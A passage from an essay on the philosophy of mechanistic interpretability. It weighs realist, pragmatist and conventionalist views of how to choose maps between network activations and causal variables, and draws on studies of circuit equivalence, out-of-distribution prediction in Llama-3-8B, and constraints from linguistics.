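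The relabelled equality circuit suggests what such a division might be. There, D₁ records whether the first pair matches but has no effect, and D₂ computes the final answer. Suppose a fault leaves D₁ stuck at 1 in this circuit, and another leaves B₁ stuck at 1 in the ordinary three-step circuit. Both circuits receive the input (0, 1, 1, 1), for which the right answer is "no".

| | Ordinary circuit, B₁ stuck at 1 | Other circuit, D₁ stuck at 1 |
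|---|---|---|
| Second intermediate variable | B₂ = 1 | D₂ = 0 |
| Answer | yes (wrong) | no (right) |

A suitable map makes both circuits implement the same algorithm, but the same kind of fault affects them differently. Under that map, the fault in D₁ makes B₁ stick at 1 and also makes B₂, which should record whether the second pair matches, hold the final answer. A realist could say that natural variables are the ones that can break or change separately. Whether they can do so doesn't depend on the interpreter, and it matters to anyone who wants to know what a network will do after damage or more training.

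Some experimental evidence also favours the realist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether linear comparisons can show that two networks use the same algorithm without anyone first identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count its members. For each procedure, they built 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. They measured whether a network's activations were closer, after the best linear transformation, to those of a variant of itself or of another network. A score of 1 means that neither was closer overall, and 0 means that the variant was always closer.

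Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. On the task of choosing between two names, Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier work had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. But they also differ in training data and design, so the low score may partly reflect those differences and not the algorithms. The result for the hand-written procedures is more convincing because the researchers knew which algorithms they were comparing.

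The hardest question for the realist is why anyone should prefer natural maps if contrived ones give equal control. Geiger and colleagues argue that they do, and this holds even for the fault in D₁, since the map correctly translates its effects. A realist can answer that building the contrived map requires knowing in advance how the network responds in every case, whereas we can learn a map that follows the network's divisions from some cases and use it on others. This is probably the best reply, but it means that natural maps give no extra control to someone who already knows every response. The realist could insist that this person had still missed how the network is organised, but would then have to explain why knowing the organisation matters apart from its uses.

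The idea of separate faults also has a gap, because gradient descent usually changes many weights at once. The parts of a circuit that could fail separately may not be the parts that training changes separately.

### Which component sets the standard?

The architectural answer derives the class of maps from what later parts of the network compute. Its advantage is that a researcher can work out the class from the network's design before proposing any algorithm. It also explains why units deserve special treatment in front of a ReLU but not in the residual stream. It can justify a non-linear map, too. In the small recurrent networks that store symbols in an onion representation, the decoder retrieves one symbol after another, so a map may do the same.

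The main difficulty is that many components read the same activations. In a transformer's residual stream, at least four of them could set the standard.

| Component | What it computes from the activations | Maps it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| One feedforward unit, before its non-linearity | A weighted sum | Linear |
| An attention score | Products of weighted sums | Quadratic |
| A whole feedforward layer | Sums of many non-linear units | Non-linear, with one hidden layer |
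| All remaining layers | Whatever the rest of the network can compute | Possibly the whole algorithm |

The difference between the top two rows matters in the Othello example. A piece's colour is the product of ownership, m, and turn, t, so a linear map cannot recover it from m and t. An attention head can compute m × t in one step, because it multiplies a query by a key and both are linear functions of the activations. Colour is therefore directly available to an attention score but not to a single feedforward unit.

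The third row allows too much. Relabelling the small equality circuit requires the function same(D₁, D₂), which for values of 0 and 1 equals

1 − D₁ − D₂ + 2 × max(0, D₁ + D₂ − 1).

A feedforward layer needs only one ReLU unit for this, since the rest is linear. If the map were allowed to be as complex as a whole layer, it could carry out a step of the algorithm itself.

One could let the component that uses the variable set the class of maps, but a researcher has to locate the variable to find out which component that is. A workable compromise is to name the component that reads the variable in the role claim. A researcher would claim that a particular attention head or feedforward unit reads "the first pair is equal" from a layer, instead of claiming that the layer contains it, and that component would set the class of maps. The claim would also be easier to refute, because blocking the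 component's access to the variable should remove the variable's effect. This still wouldn't exclude every parasite feature, because a component may not use everything it could read.

### Accepting every map and asking for more later

Geiger and colleagues take a pragmatic approach. They keep their minimal notion of implementation and restrict maps only when someone wants to explain or predict. They give three reasons why people usually do. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour. They often want to know what the system will do after further learning. Tasks are also usually open-ended, so no list of examples fully defines them.

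Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes have the same relation (matching or not matching) as two faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work for a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails, the variable we called "sameness" was at best sameness within a limited domain. Likewise, a network has to bring new inputs into the states the algorithm already uses. A contrived map gives little reason to expect the network to do so.

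Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. They also expect simple, general algorithms to be good guesses about systems that learn well, because the principles that help us describe a task briefly may resemble those that help a learner generalise. So they can use simplicity as a guide without making it a condition for implementation.

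With this approach, two researchers who disagree about whether networks have natural divisions can still agree to compare their maps on new inputs. They can also test a map's value by experiment.

### Do located variables predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to locate variables on familiar inputs, and then tried to predict whether the model would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly. They used five tasks:

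- Indirect object identification (IOI) is the familiar choice between two names.
- PriceTag asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds.
- RAVEL tests factual knowledge.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP tests whether the model follows an instruction.

Researchers knew the model's algorithm well only for the first two. For MMLU, they knew little more than the multiple-choice format.

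Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether an answer came about through the located variable. For IOI, it works as follows.

1. Collect sentences that the model completes correctly, such as one where the right answer is "Ana", the first of the names Ana and Ben.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and note its answer. Suppose it chooses the second name.
3. Copy the variable for "first or second" from the new sentence into the sentence about Ana and Ben. If the model's choice came from this variable, the answer should change to "Ben".
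4. Repeat this with many of the collected sentences. The share of successful swaps is the score for the new answer.

A high score predicts that the new answer is correct. The method requires neither the right answer nor examples of the model's mistakes, but it assumes that the model makes mistakes when it departs from its usual mechanism. If the variable took the wrong value and the answer followed from it, the score would still be high.

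The researchers compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to predict correctness from the activations. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for one of the two changes they made to each task, using the best of four confidence measures.

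| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Same kind of probe at located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| IOI, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
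| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. But when UnlearnHP prompts became longer, confidence in the answer scored higher than simulation (0.931 versus 0.860). Testing only on familiar inputs would have missed much of the difference between methods. On ordinary PriceTag questions, a probe at the last token scored 0.955 and simulation scored 0.907, but the probe fell to 0.627 when the currency changed.

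The two probe columns use the same kind of probe, so comparing them isolates the effect of location. The gain is large for IOI and close to zero for MMLU and UnlearnHP. In some tasks the located variable is at the last token, which probably explains the lack of a gain there. *Value probing*, which takes less compute and measures how clearly the located variable takes one of its usual values, was less reliable and reached only 0.611 for IOI in a different language.

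These results support looking for causally relevant variables, but they don't favour any particular class of maps, because Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. A direct test would compare how well a rotation and a RevNet with equal IIA predict behaviour on new inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest using AUC to choose between representations with similar IIA. In their data, AUC generally rose with IIA, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some representations in early layers had very high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

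Parasite features might fail this test for the same reason. If the model doesn't use the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, that direction could look normal even when the addition goes wrong. Swaps would then succeed equally often for right and wrong answers. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

### Does successful prediction need an explanation?

The realist will ask why some maps predict new behaviour and others don't. Maps carried over to new names in a trained model but not in an untrained one, probably because the trained model processes different names in the same way, which it would do even if nobody made a prediction. If facts like this explain all successful predictions, the pragmatist is relying on something very close to naturalness.

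Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument against judging interpretability only by success on well-chosen practical tasks, the approach Neel Nanda and colleagues recommended in 2025. Success on such a task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on the first and fail on the rest. Otherwise, failures under new conditions will be unexpected. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone rephrases the question, and probes that stop working on different data.

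A pragmatist can accept that successful predictions have explanations without accepting a general ranking of natural maps. Predictions about names may succeed because the model treats names alike, and predictions about arithmetic may succeed because of something about digits. The realist needs these facts to have something in common that we could identify before seeing which predictions succeed, and no account of this exists yet. Still, the pragmatist can't treat prediction as the whole of explanation, because a confidence score can predict errors without identifying any variable. The predictions of a role claim differ because they depend on a specific mechanism.

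Pragmatists also have to choose which new inputs matter. A map may still work when the inputs use a different currency but fail when they are in a different language. How serious that failure is depends on how people use the model.

### Choosing variables for a purpose

A conventionalist treats this dependence on purposes as central. On this view, the choice of maps reflects the interpreter's language and aims, just as the shortest description of a direction depends on the coding language. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy without assuming linearity, and its advice to decide case by case fits the conventionalist view.

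Philosophers of causation face the same choice outside neural networks. Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015) notes that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about which causes are present in the same system. The conventionalist can also point out that interventionism, the theory of causation behind much of this research, has a practical aim, which *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) describes as defining causal concepts that help people reason about how to manipulate things. Woodward first defined causes relative to a chosen set of variables and later removed this relativity from the most general definition.

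*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists should justify variables on even more practical grounds, namely the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. Rotations fit this account well, since researchers chose them partly for convenience.

But Woodward thinks some choices are better than others, and defends criteria for choosing. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses one, using total cholesterol as an example. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which doesn't. "Raise total cholesterol by 10 points" is ambiguous because the effect on heart disease depends on which part goes up.

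Directions in a network can be ambiguous in the same way. Take again the two units that store p + q and q, with both units at 0. The quantity p is the first unit minus the second, and we want to set it to 1. Three different states do this:

| State of the two units | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A claim that a direction "controls" a variable p is incomplete until the researcher says what stays fixed. This requirement is objective, but it doesn't exclude contrived maps, because an invertible map always specifies the other coordinates and so makes every intervention exact.

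The best objection to the conventionalist is that the choice of maps has consequences that a mere convention wouldn't have. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves every prediction the same, but switching from rotations to RevNets makes the wrong algorithm fit the networks trained on three pairs. The conventionalist can reply that we choose only the purpose, and that the network determines which maps serve it.

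Joshi and colleagues' account of purposes supports this reply. To separate two classes, a researcher may need to know a representation only up to an invertible linear change and a shift. To steer a concept, they may need only the right subspace, not the right axes within it. To edit individual facts, they need the individual elements. The task determines how much ambiguity is acceptable, and researchers can then test experimentally whether a method leaves more than that.

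They also argue that what we can learn about a system depends on how we can interact with it. A magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. But one filing was already magnetised before anyone tested it, so what we learn isn't a convention just because it depends on our interactions.

Researchers often leave the strength of their claims unclear. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. These judgements rest on how people usually understand verbs such as "encodes", so they measure ambiguous wording, not how many claims are false.

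### Constraints from linguistics

Researchers can also take constraints from an established theory of the task. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that the search for alignment maps is still essentially unconstrained, and that linguistics can supply explicit restrictions that experiments could refute. Its case studies come from phonology (sound systems) and morphology (how words are built).

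The English plural, for example, sounds like "s" in "caps" and like "z" in "cabs". The difference depends on *voicing*, the vibration of the vocal cords, which also separates t from d and k from g. Phonologists treat voicing as one feature shared by all these pairs. A researcher could therefore require one map for voicing to work for all of them, which would rule out a map that needs a separate rule for every consonant. With a map trained on p and b and on t and d, copying voicing from "bag" into "back" should change the plural ending from "s" to "z" without affecting the rest of the word.

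The theory also suggests comparing a model trained only on text with one trained on sounds. English spelling uses the letter s in both "caps" and "cabs", so the text model should be less likely to represent voicing here. If a flexible map found voicing equally easily in both models, the map might be computing the variable itself rather than finding it in the text model's activations.

Such constraints are principled in that they come from evidence gathered independently of the network, and researchers can state them in advance. They can also rule out spurious maps that a restriction to linear functions would allow. Sutter and colleagues could recognise their first parasite feature as spurious because a subject's gender doesn't determine whether an English verb is singular or plural. But the constraints have to fit the language, since Russian past-tense verbs do change with the subject's gender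 and a multilingual model may represent such connections.

The main weakness of domain theory is that it may not describe how a network performs the task. Months form a cycle, yet Llama answers questions about them by ordinary addition. The false carry variable was more believable because it came from a sound theory of arithmetic. Domain theory is most useful when it predicts results for cases outside the training set, such as k and g after training on the other consonants, because those predictions can be tested on the network and shown to be wrong.
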